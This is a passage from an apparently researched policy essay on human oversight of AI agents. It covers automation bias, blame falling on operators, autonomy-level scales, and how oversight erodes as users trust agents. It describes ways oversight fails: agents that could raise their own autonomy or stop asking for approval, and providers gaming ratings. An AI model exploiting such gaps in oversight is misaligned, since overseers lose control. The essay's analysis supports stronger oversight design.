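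A visible failure can make reviewers more alert, but perhaps only briefly. In the programming experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. These are small numbers from a few people. If the pattern holds, an agency that plants one error a month can measure how well its officials review, but can't expect the planted errors to keep them alert.

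The evidence on workload is indirect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when under a heavy mental load. Anthropic's testers likewise stopped fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated. Both findings support a limit on caseloads, but the benefits agency cannot tell from them whether an official should review 40 claims a day or 100.

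Explanations of the system's output have helped less than many people expected. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the output is much easier than doing the task oneself. For example, an official can check "Refused because the file contains no hospital report" in seconds if it comes with a link to the unanswered request, but she cannot check "Medical severity: 0.31" that quickly.

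### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The best-known case discussed in these terms is the first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving test car. On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

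The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the manufacturer's emergency braking to switch off whenever its own software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two operators to one. The board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

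In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez was the only person to face criminal charges. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez could brake the car and might have prevented the death if she had been watching, so she was partly at fault. But Uber had assigned one person to watch, for hours, a car that usually drove itself well, and vigilance researchers had long predicted that people would do such a job badly. Both Vasquez and Uber can be responsible for the same death. The legal outcome was lopsided because only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

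A wrongful arrest in Detroit is closer to a pure moral crumple zone, though the investigators had also been careless. According to Green, police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the technology blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer, even though it had chosen to use a system that the chief knew was nearly always wrong. The EU's data-protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns organisations against using human oversight to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

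### The case for a named person

A serious counterargument is that if nobody in particular has to answer for wrongful refusals, everyone at the agency can blame the software and has little reason to spend money on preventing them. An official who knows she will have to defend a refusal is more likely to ask for the missing records or complain that she has too little time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers some support for this, noting that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with accountability, among other things.

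However, accountability can discourage an official from overriding the system. If she accepts a wrong recommendation, she can say that she followed the system, but if she overrides a correct one, she alone is to blame. An official with 90 seconds per claim may therefore find it safest to agree with the software every time. The argument for holding a named person accountable is stronger for the agency's director, who can change the conditions of the review.

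In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, questioned the use of a human in the loop to govern AI. They suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more, according to Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an AI agent takes is unlikely to be realistic, and that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

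*BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that companies had told the Bank of England much the same in February. But the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that a working group still listed a human in the loop among the features that can make generative AI more transparent, alongside adversarial testing and auditable records of decisions.

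British banks already have to name senior managers responsible for particular parts of the business, and regulators can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. A manager responsible for a trading agent won't see most of its trades, but she can set its limits, pay for monitoring and switch it off. Accountability gives her a reason to set up checks that catch errors, provided that she expects a penalty if she fails. The aftermath of Herzberg's death shows that managers can't be assumed to expect one.

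### Proof before use

Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring government agencies to assume that human oversight doesn't work until evidence shows that it does. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and show that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan.

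To get the evidence, developers would first run quick experiments with laypeople, then test the staff who would use the system. After adopting the system, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking whether officials' overrides differ by race. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, similarly argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued for writing such tests into the EU's AI Act. Article 14 of the Act, as adopted, does not mention them.

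The tests would need to be larger than an agency might expect. If officials catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. The agency couldn't tell whether its officials miss a fifth of the errors or nearly two thirds. If they catch 120 of 200, the interval narrows to between 53 and 67 per cent. With a planted error in one claim in ten, that larger test would require 2,000 reviews. At ten minutes each, they would take about 333 hours, or two months' work for one person. A large benefits agency can spare the time, but a small town might have to share the test with others that use the same system.

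As with Spain's test mode, the officials know they are being tested, which makes a pass less convincing but a failure more so, because officials who miss most errors when they are being especially careful are unlikely to catch more in routine work.

If officials are there mainly to hear claimants, the agency should check whether claimants can reach an official and whether the official changes the decision when told something relevant. The share of errors that officials catch is the wrong test of that role.

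If oversight fails its test, Green would allow mainly automated decisions only where the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision requires little discretion. Disability claims require a lot of discretion, so by default officials would decide them alone. This would be justified only if officials did better alone than with the system, and the results of Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people often do better with AI than without it, even though they are bad at catching its errors. The agency should therefore test officials alone, the system alone and the two together on the same claims, and publish all three error rates.

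## Levels of autonomy and what they measure

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act ties oversight measures to a system's "level of autonomy" but provides no scale for it. Engineers and psychologists have proposed several since the 1970s. On each scale, a person does everything at the bottom and the machine does everything at the top, but the levels in between are defined differently. Some scales are based on who makes the choice, others on who has to keep watch or on what an organisation has authorised. The benefits agency's agent can therefore rank near the top of one scale and in the middle of another.

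### Ten levels for undersea vehicles

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their report is best known for its ten levels of automation. Researchers usually cite these in the version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which runs roughly as follows:

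| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
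| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

The benefits agency's first-year system is at level 4 if the official reads its recommendation and then enters her own decision, or at level 5 if her signature triggers the payment. The second-year system, which decides claims while officials follow the results on a screen, is at level 7. Between levels 5 and 6, the human goes from being in the loop to being on the loop.

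The ranks measure different things at different levels. From level 1 to level 4, they measure how much of the choice the computer makes. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the person does nothing. At levels 7, 8 and 9, the computer has the same power to act, and only the person's knowledge of its actions changes. If the agency stopped sending its officials a list of the agent's payments but still answered their questions, the agent would rise from level 7 to level 8 while making the same payments.

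Other researchers reduced the number of levels. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes a five-level scale that Endsley and Kiris published in 1995. The levels differ only in who decides and who acts. From lowest to highest, they are no automation, decision support, a system that needs the person's agreement to act, a system that acts unless the person vetoes it, and full automation. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, also includes a list of levels of automation, ordered "from high to low".

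### Four functions instead of one

Parasuraman and colleagues argued that a machine can take over four functions, each to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In a hospital, for example, software might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, use them to make a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and deliver a drug through an automatic pump. The hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and still leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

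The result is a profile of four ratings. Suppose the benefits agency lets software collect all the records and summarise the medical evidence, has an official decide the claim without a recommendation from the software, and then lets software make the payment. Automation is high for gathering, analysing and acting but absent for deciding, so no single rank on the ten-level scale describes this arrangement well.

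The model was meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They should first consider how automation would affect the workload, attention and skills of the people who work with it, among other effects, and then how reliable it is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. The effects on people matter because, as Parasuraman and colleagues put it, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

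### Six levels for cars

The best-known scale outside research is the one for driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards organisation. It has six levels:

| Level | What the system controls | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system can't cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing continuously, though it may give warnings | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
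| 2 | Steering and speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | All of the driving, under set conditions | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | All of the driving, under set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | All of the driving, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

The most important step is from level 2 to level 3, where the task of watching the road passes from the driver to the system. Cars at both levels might follow a motorway lane equally smoothly, but a level 2 driver must watch the road the whole time. At level 3, the driver may look away as long as she is ready to take over when the car signals her to. The lane-keeping systems under UN Regulation No. 157 work this way.

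A driving automation level specifies who should be watching the road, but only a study of drivers can show whether they are. At level 2, the driver is still responsible for watching but may stop doing so. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed evidence, with some studies finding that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on.

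A higher SAE level doesn't necessarily mean a more capable car. A shuttle can be at level 4 if it drives itself around a quiet campus at 20 kilometres an hour and stops safely when something goes wrong. A car that handles motorway traffic at several times that speed is at level 3 if it needs its driver as a backup.

SAE's standard also rates a feature by what its maker designed it to do. A self-driving prototype can therefore be at level 4 even though a test driver must watch the road at every moment, as Rafaela Vasquez was supposed to do in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg. Because the level describes the future product, the test driver's duties have to be found in the test arrangements.

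### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Controls the agent must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | The user manages the plan, and calls or approves each action |
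| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can edit or take over the agent's part | Either side can hand over control, and both see the progress |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but asks for changes instead of making them | Good ways to collect feedback |
| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent gets stuck or wants to do something consequential | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set |
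| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs | An emergency off-switch |

The essay's running example is an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools, computer and request are the same at every level. At level 1 the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when she asks. At level 3 the agent plans and does most of the work but asks her which literature to explore further, and might ask what she wants from the final report. At level 4 the agent picks a format for the report and asks her only to confirm it. At level 5 it writes the whole report, and she can intervene only by switching it off.

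Feng and colleagues use this example to show that autonomy is a design decision. A highly capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a simple agent can run alone on a narrow task. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools, much as IMDA separates autonomy from action-space.

They accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but think it could be justified in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. It could also be justified for a task so complex that the user's involvement makes the result worse. Experiments suggest this does happen when the AI is better at the task than the people working with it.

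The framework for AI agents from Singapore's IMDA refers readers to the essay but describes four degrees of human involvement instead of five, leaving out the consultant. The degrees differ mainly in how often the agent needs approval. When the agent proposes and the human operates, the agent needs approval for every action. When the two collaborate, it needs approval at significant steps. When the agent operates and the human approves, it needs approval only at critical steps or failures, and when the agent operates and the human observes, it never needs approval.

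### Certificates of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates" to agents. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company.

To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests, then grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a different environment, though a minor change might get a quicker review.

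Other developers could use the certificates when they combine agents. A group of only level 1 agents would do nothing, since each would wait for instructions, and a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that it would be hard to steer or audit. Certificates could also help with risk assessment. Feng and colleagues object to safety thresholds based on whether an agent can complete a task entirely alone, such as earning its own revenue, because an agent that earns money as soon as its user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no click.

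The issuer would need a way to measure autonomy, and here the proposal has a problem. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. Otherwise the testers repeat the tasks with increasing user involvement until it succeeds, and the involvement it needed determines its level.

Suppose the benefits agency's agent decides 90 per cent of test claims correctly by itself and 96 per cent when an official can approve or reject its main actions. It would be at level 4 if the required success rate were 95 per cent, but at level 5 if the required rate were 85 per cent. The test therefore partly measures how good the agent is, although Feng and colleagues want to keep capability and autonomy separate. A bad agent designed to run without supervision could get a low rating because it fails so often. An issuer should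 also check which actions the agent takes without waiting for anyone, whether or not they are correct.

### Capability and permission

An employee may be able to do a task alone and still need her manager's approval. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, who all work for the oil company ExxonMobil, apply this idea to AI agents. They rate what a system is technically able to do from C1 to C5, and what the organisation allows it to do from A1 to A5. Each capability level sets a ceiling on the permission level:

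| Capability | Highest permission |
|---|---|
| C1: recognises patterns and gives results when called | A1: carries out single tasks when a person calls it |
| C2: reasons well enough to help with decisions | A2: gives advice, while people take all the actions |
| C3: plans and uses tools to complete a task that people define | A3: acts under supervision, with approval, reversibility or other protection |
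| C4: works out and completes many steps from a goal | A4: pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval of individual steps |
| C5: runs a whole operation, monitors itself and adapts | A5: makes decisions by itself under policies that people set beforehand |

An organisation first rates the system's capability, which sets the highest permission level it could consider. It then assesses whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering the possible damage, whether anyone can undo the system's actions, and who is accountable. If the risk is too high, it considers a lower level. If the risk is still too high at A1, the organisation should redesign the system before using it. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

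ExxonMobil has applied the procedure to a system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. A supervising agent sends each request to specialised agents that detect gaps, read logs to find the cause and start repair jobs. Each specialised agent is at C3, but together they can turn the goal "find and fix data gaps" into a series of steps, which puts the whole system at C4. The company allows it only A3, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. A person monitors the results and approves consequential actions.

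The company was stricter with a system that helps engineers deal with some 20,000 oil-field reports a year. The system is at C3, but the company lets it only give advice (A2). Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source, interpreting them takes engineering judgement, and engineers can't easily correct wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well.

These cases show that an organisation can use the two scales to reach and explain a decision, but not whether the decisions improved safety. Zheng and colleagues report no error rates or comparison with other methods, and they leave evaluation to future work. Reversibility, on which A3 partly depends, is also hard to judge. Zheng and colleagues describe the data repairs as reversible but warn that a bad repair can cause unnoticed errors, which can't be reversed until someone finds them.

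The ceilings seem too rigid for simple systems. Suppose the benefits agency uses a short program to add the annual increase to every payment. The program can't reason or plan, so its ceiling is A1, which means a person should start each task. Yet this program may be much safer to run alone than an agent that can plan. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tightly limited scope, but their table of ceilings doesn't allow this.

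### Rating the benefits agent

Suppose the agency runs its third-year agent under four rules. The agent requests records and orders payments of up to 2,000 euros by itself. An official must approve larger payments. Letters go out after a one-day delay so that an official can withdraw them first. Every evening, officials receive a list of everything the agent has done.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the agent is at level 5 for large payments, level 6 for letters and level 7 for small payments. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it has a single rating, level 4, because it plans and does the work itself and involves officials mainly to approve consequential actions.

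On the permission scale of Zheng and colleagues, the agent could be at A3 or A4. An assessor who believes that officials can withdraw bad letters and recover mistaken payments would choose A3. Another might choose A4, on the grounds that a claimant can't return money she has spent on food and that few officials will read the letters within a day. Both would rate the agent's capability C4, since it can work out the steps itself when told to settle a claim.

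The differences become clearer if the agency changes one thing at a time:

| Change | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues, permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials get the evening list only if they ask for it | Small payments rise from 7 to 8 | Still 4 | May rise to A4, as supervision is weaker |
| Officials approve only payments above 20,000 euros | Payments between 2,000 and 20,000 euros rise from 5 to 7 | Still 4, as some payments need approval | May rise to A4, as more actions escape supervision |
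| The provider installs a more capable model | No change | No change | No change, though the capability rating may rise |
| The number of claims doubles | No change | No change | No change, unless the agency repeats its risk assessment |

The second change probably poses the greatest risk to the agency's budget, yet it leaves one of the three ratings unchanged. The last change could double the number of people harmed at a given error rate without changing any of the ratings.

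To use the role-based scale, the agency must also decide who the user is. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request for the agent's services. If a claimant's online application starts the agent, she is the user, although she can't approve a payment, read the logs or switch the agent off. The user can also be another AI agent. An agent that gets its approvals from other software could then be at level 4 with no person involved, so a law that required level 4 or below would not guarantee human oversight unless it also required a human approver.

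If the agency applied Zheng and colleagues' procedure to refusals, it would probably return to its first-year system. Refusing disability benefits takes judgement, is hard to check against an independent source and can have irreversible effects. ExxonMobil gave much the same reasons for limiting its engineering assistant to advice. But limiting the system to advice protects claimants only if officials actually assess that advice, and an A2 rating doesn't show whether they do.

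### What happens to people as automation rises

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over later functions, such as deciding as well as analysing, or did more within the same function. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This measure is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

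As automation increased, people and machines together did better at routine work (an average tau of 0.51 across 16 experiments). When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had worked with more automation did worse (−0.34 across nine experiments). They also tended to know less about what was happening (−0.29) and to report a lower workload (−0.24), though the workload results varied widely and narrowly missed statistical significance. Onnasch and her colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall.

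The trade-off looked steepest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this step, the average was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is more a reason for further research than a reliable estimate. It suggests that the agency's officials might keep their skills better if their software assembles and analyses the file but does not recommend a decision.

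The meta-analysis found no middle level of automation that avoids the trade-off, which fits Bainbridge's argument that better automation calls for more training. In the experiments behind the breakdown results, people had to take over the task after the automation had failed completely, so those results don't show how well officials notice a wrong refusal while the agent appears to be working.

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and none let participants experience a failure during training. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, doubt that predictions based on levels of automation hold in complex workplaces. They agree with another researcher, Kaber, that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators actually do, and that research should move from artificial tasks to real workplace problems. The benefits agency should therefore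 treat the lumberjack effect as a likely risk of unknown size.

### Levels in contracts and laws

Levels give people from different professions a common vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues designed theirs for reviews that include lawyers and risk managers as well as engineers, and use informal labels such as "eyes on" for A3 and "mind off" for A5. The benefits agency could state in its contract that the agent may operate at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The supplier would then know that the agent needs an approval function and that an off-switch alone wouldn't meet the contract.

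Lawmakers could also use autonomy levels to trigger duties. A law might require a named supervisor whenever a system acts without prior approval, or independent tests before a system takes irreversible actions alone. A company could then work out its duties before buying a system, which is difficult when the law requires only "appropriate" oversight. If every agency reported levels on the same scale, a parliament or an auditor could compare them and ask why one lets its agent refuse claims alone while another requires an official's approval.

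The main objection is that a single number combines several things that vary independently. Onnasch and her colleagues ran into this problem when they defined the scale for their 2014 meta-analysis. Suppose one benefits system analyses medical evidence by itself but leaves the decision and payment to an official, while another gives the official little help with the evidence but decides simple claims and pays them. The first has more automation at an earlier stage, and the second has some at later stages. The researchers saw no way to rank such a pair without a measure of how much each stage counts, and they doubted that anyone could construct one. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included such a comparison.

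A single number can also mislead a regulator. An agent that can only draft internal notes may rank at the top of a scale because nobody approves the notes, while an agent that can move money ranks lower because an official approves the largest transfers. If strict duties began at the top level, they would apply to the agent that writes notes but not to the one that moves money. A provider could also avoid those duties by adding an approval request for an action that almost never occurs, which would move its agent from level 5 to level 4.

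A rough scale of autonomy leaves things out, as every summary does, but people can use it more easily than a long technical description. This makes levels useful in a conversation or a first screening. They are less suitable for determining legal duties, because a company then gains from a low rating and has a reason to exploit whatever the scale omits.

A regulator could keep most of the advantages by rating each consequential action separately. For each action, the benefits agency would record whether the agent waits for a person, whether anyone can undo the action, and the most money or people it can affect. Payments, refusals and record requests would each have an entry, and the strictest duties would apply to the riskiest of them. The record would take about a page, short enough for a contract, and would be much harder to manipulate than a single number.

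## Fixed levels and systems that change

A level of autonomy describes a system at the time someone rates it. The benefits agency might rate its agent in January, decide how many officials should oversee it, and write both into the contract. By autumn, the provider may have replaced the underlying model, the agency may have connected the agent to another database, and the officials may have stopped reading most of its letters. If nobody has repeated the rating, the number of officials is still based on the one from January.

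The argument against fixed levels can be put in four steps:

1. A law or an organisation sets oversight duties by a level that someone assigns before release.
2. The autonomy that the system exercises changes after release.
3. The change does not by itself lead anyone to assign a new level.
4. The duties can therefore come to fit a system that no longer exists.

A level that describes a system's behaviour goes out of date when the behaviour changes. A level that caps what the system may do can last longer if software enforces the cap, because a more capable model is still subject to it. Zheng and colleagues, whose ExxonMobil scheme rates capability and permission separately, wanted their levels to be stable and warn that levels tied to particular models or benchmarks risk becoming obsolete. They also want organisations to be able to raise or lower an agent's permission without rating its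 capability again. But even an enforced cap can become unsuitable, because the organisation chose it based on error rates and losses that can change.

A system's autonomy in use can change when the system learns or is updated, when someone adds tools or memory, when the division of work shifts during a task, or when users come to trust the system more. The argument is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

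### New models, new tools and memory

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a vendor of recruitment software that replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version. The software's accuracy changes significantly, but its level of autonomy stays the same because it still only ranks applicants. The employer probably decided how closely recruiters should check the ranking based on what it knew about how often the ranking was wrong, and that knowledge is now out of date.

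An update can also change how much an agent decides alone. Suppose the benefits agent used to send officials questions about 12 of every 100 claims because a letter was ambiguous, and with the new model it sends questions about only three. Its tools and permissions are the same, and officials still approve the same payments. But the agent now interprets the ambiguous letters in nine more claims by itself, and officials may notice only that they receive fewer questions.

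Updating one system can affect another that nobody has touched. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The provider of the first system retrains it on data from more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The retraining also slightly changes what the risk ratings mean, so the ward system may miss patients whose condition is getting worse, even though neither system's level has changed.

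The argument applies less well to new tools, because somebody has to install them. An agency that gives its AI agent access to the payment system knows it has done so, and can require a new rating before the change. If it doesn't require one, its procedures are more at fault than the idea of levels.

Memory is harder to control. Suppose an official tells the agent in March that one clinic's report is unreliable. She means only the report in a single claim, but the agent stores the remark and gives less weight to every report from that clinic for the rest of the year. Nobody has changed the model, the tools or the permissions. To notice this, the agency would need a list of what the agent has stored and someone to review it.

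### When the division of work shifts during a task

Some systems change levels by design. A car with automated lane keeping is at SAE level 3 in motorway traffic and at a lower level once the driver takes over. Researchers use the term adjustable autonomy for arrangements in which the division of work between person and system shifts during use. The person or the system can make the shift, or both can follow a rule, such as returning a task to the person whenever the system's confidence is low.

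An experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) suggests that such changes can help people stay alert. Participants in a flight simulation monitored an automated engine display while steering and managing fuel. During the first 40 minutes, they detected few of the automation's failures. Some participants then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, they detected significantly more failures than participants who had never done the task by hand. This supports Bainbridge's advice to give operators a short period of manual control in each work shift, although a simulated engine display is very different from a disability claim.

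Recent work tries to have the agent learn when to ask for help. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a coding agent that records which commands a developer approves or rejects, how she edits its proposals and how she corrects its plans. It turns this history into written policies that determine when and how often it seeks her help. Its developers have not yet tested the prototype with users. Learning from approvals is also risky because people approve nearly all requests, and in Anthropic's experiment they approved most of the dangerous ones. The agent could interpret a tired user's habit of clicking "yes" as permission to stop asking.

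The main drawback of adjustable autonomy is that people lose track of whether they or the system are in control. On 6 July 2013, the crew of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco believing that the autothrottle, which controls engine power, was maintaining their speed. The pilot had earlier done something that put it into a mode that did not control speed. The plane became too slow, struck a sea wall and crashed, killing three passengers. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control among the causes, and the complexity of the automation among the contributing factors.

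Any single fixed level of autonomy will be wrong part of the time for a system that changes. Since this is known in advance, the agency could instead specify a range of levels and a rule for moving between them. For example, an agent that normally sent letters after a one-day delay could switch to waiting for approval whenever its confidence was low, but only an official could switch it back. The screen would always have to show which arrangement was in force. A mistaken switch would then usually take up some of officials' time, whereas an agent that could increase its own autonomy might send hundreds of letters that officials thought they were still approving.

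### Users who come to trust the system

People can also give a system more freedom without changing the software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions.

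More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This would be a move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

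That is plausible, but the figures don't prove it. Only about a third of interruptions corrected the agent or gave it missing technical information. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to do the next step themselves. Turn length matters too. If an experienced user's turns last twice as long as a beginner's, interrupting 9 per cent of them means slightly fewer interruptions per hour than the beginner's 5 per cent.

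The two groups may also have differed from the start. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may already have trusted the agent more. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may reflect people learning to change a setting.

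Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it used its own model to sort the reasons for interruptions and judge how complex each task was. The company discloses that the model sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so its estimate that 73 per cent of agents' individual actions across many customers' software appeared to have a human in the loop is probably too high. Anthropic ends the study by advising lawmakers not to require approval of every action, which also suits its interests as a seller of agents. The advice may be right, but lawmakers should also seek evidence from others.

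*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence from almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions, shared voluntarily by developers. Users of Claude Code interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, a rate that was stable over time. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, whereas Anthropic had found that it asked more often than users interrupted. The developers were early adopters working on public code, so the two samples aren't directly comparable. Still, an organisation would be unwise to count an agent's questions as a safeguard until it has measured how often its own agent asks.

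Baumann and colleagues did not compare users by experience, so their data can't confirm the rise to 9 per cent. The data do show that the division of work can change a lot while the rate of interruptions stays the same. The share of sessions in which agents wrote more than 99 per cent of the final code grew from under 20 per cent to over 50 per cent in eight months. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of their prompts. But a steady rate of intervention did not make the code equally safe. Code from sessions where agents wrote almost all of it introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote it together.

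*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that those who considered monitoring more demanding also agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. When asked about giving agents more autonomy, 59 per cent of respondents wanted limits on what agents can do, a clear view of their actions, or a way to undo them. Limits were the most common of the three. One developer wanted to decide what the agent could access, change, delete or deploy without having to supervise every action.

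Users' trust seems to have kept growing since Anthropic's study. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic also said this share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Automated screening has since become the default for most subscribers, so the figures of 20 and 40 per cent now describe an older version of the product. Company administrators can fix a mode for their whole organisation.

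The argument against fixed levels is strongest when officials become less attentive over time, because an administrator can't prevent that by fixing a setting. The agency would discover that the approval step had become less effective since it rated the system only by monitoring the officials, for example by planting errors or measuring how long they spend on each refusal.

### The dispute about levels

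Researchers criticised levels of autonomy long before the current AI agents existed. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended abandoning them. It argued that a single vehicle can be at several levels at once, because it performs some functions under close human control while performing others alone. The division of work also varies between the phases of a mission. The board wanted developers to specify which decisions belong to people and which to machines, and how this changes during the mission.

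Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) made a related criticism in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They distinguished a machine's ability to look after itself from its freedom from outside control, two properties that a single scale combines. They also argued that machines are autonomous only for certain tasks in certain situations. On their view, a plan to raise a system from level 3 to level 4 gives engineers little information about how people and the machine will work together.

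In 2018 David Kaber, who had done experiments on levels of automation for years, published an article questioning the assumptions behind these frameworks. The journal published replies from other researchers alongside it. Mica Endsley defended levels as a key part of design, because the choice of level affects how well people understand what is happening and how well they can take over. Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the model with four functions, also defended them. A simple framework can be useful if it predicts something, and the lumberjack effect is some evidence that this one does.

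Other replies were more critical. Christopher Miller pointed out that even a good scale loses information by cutting a continuous range into steps. Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich wanted designers to analyse how people and machines depend on each other in each part of a task. Jamieson and Skraaning considered abandoning levels.

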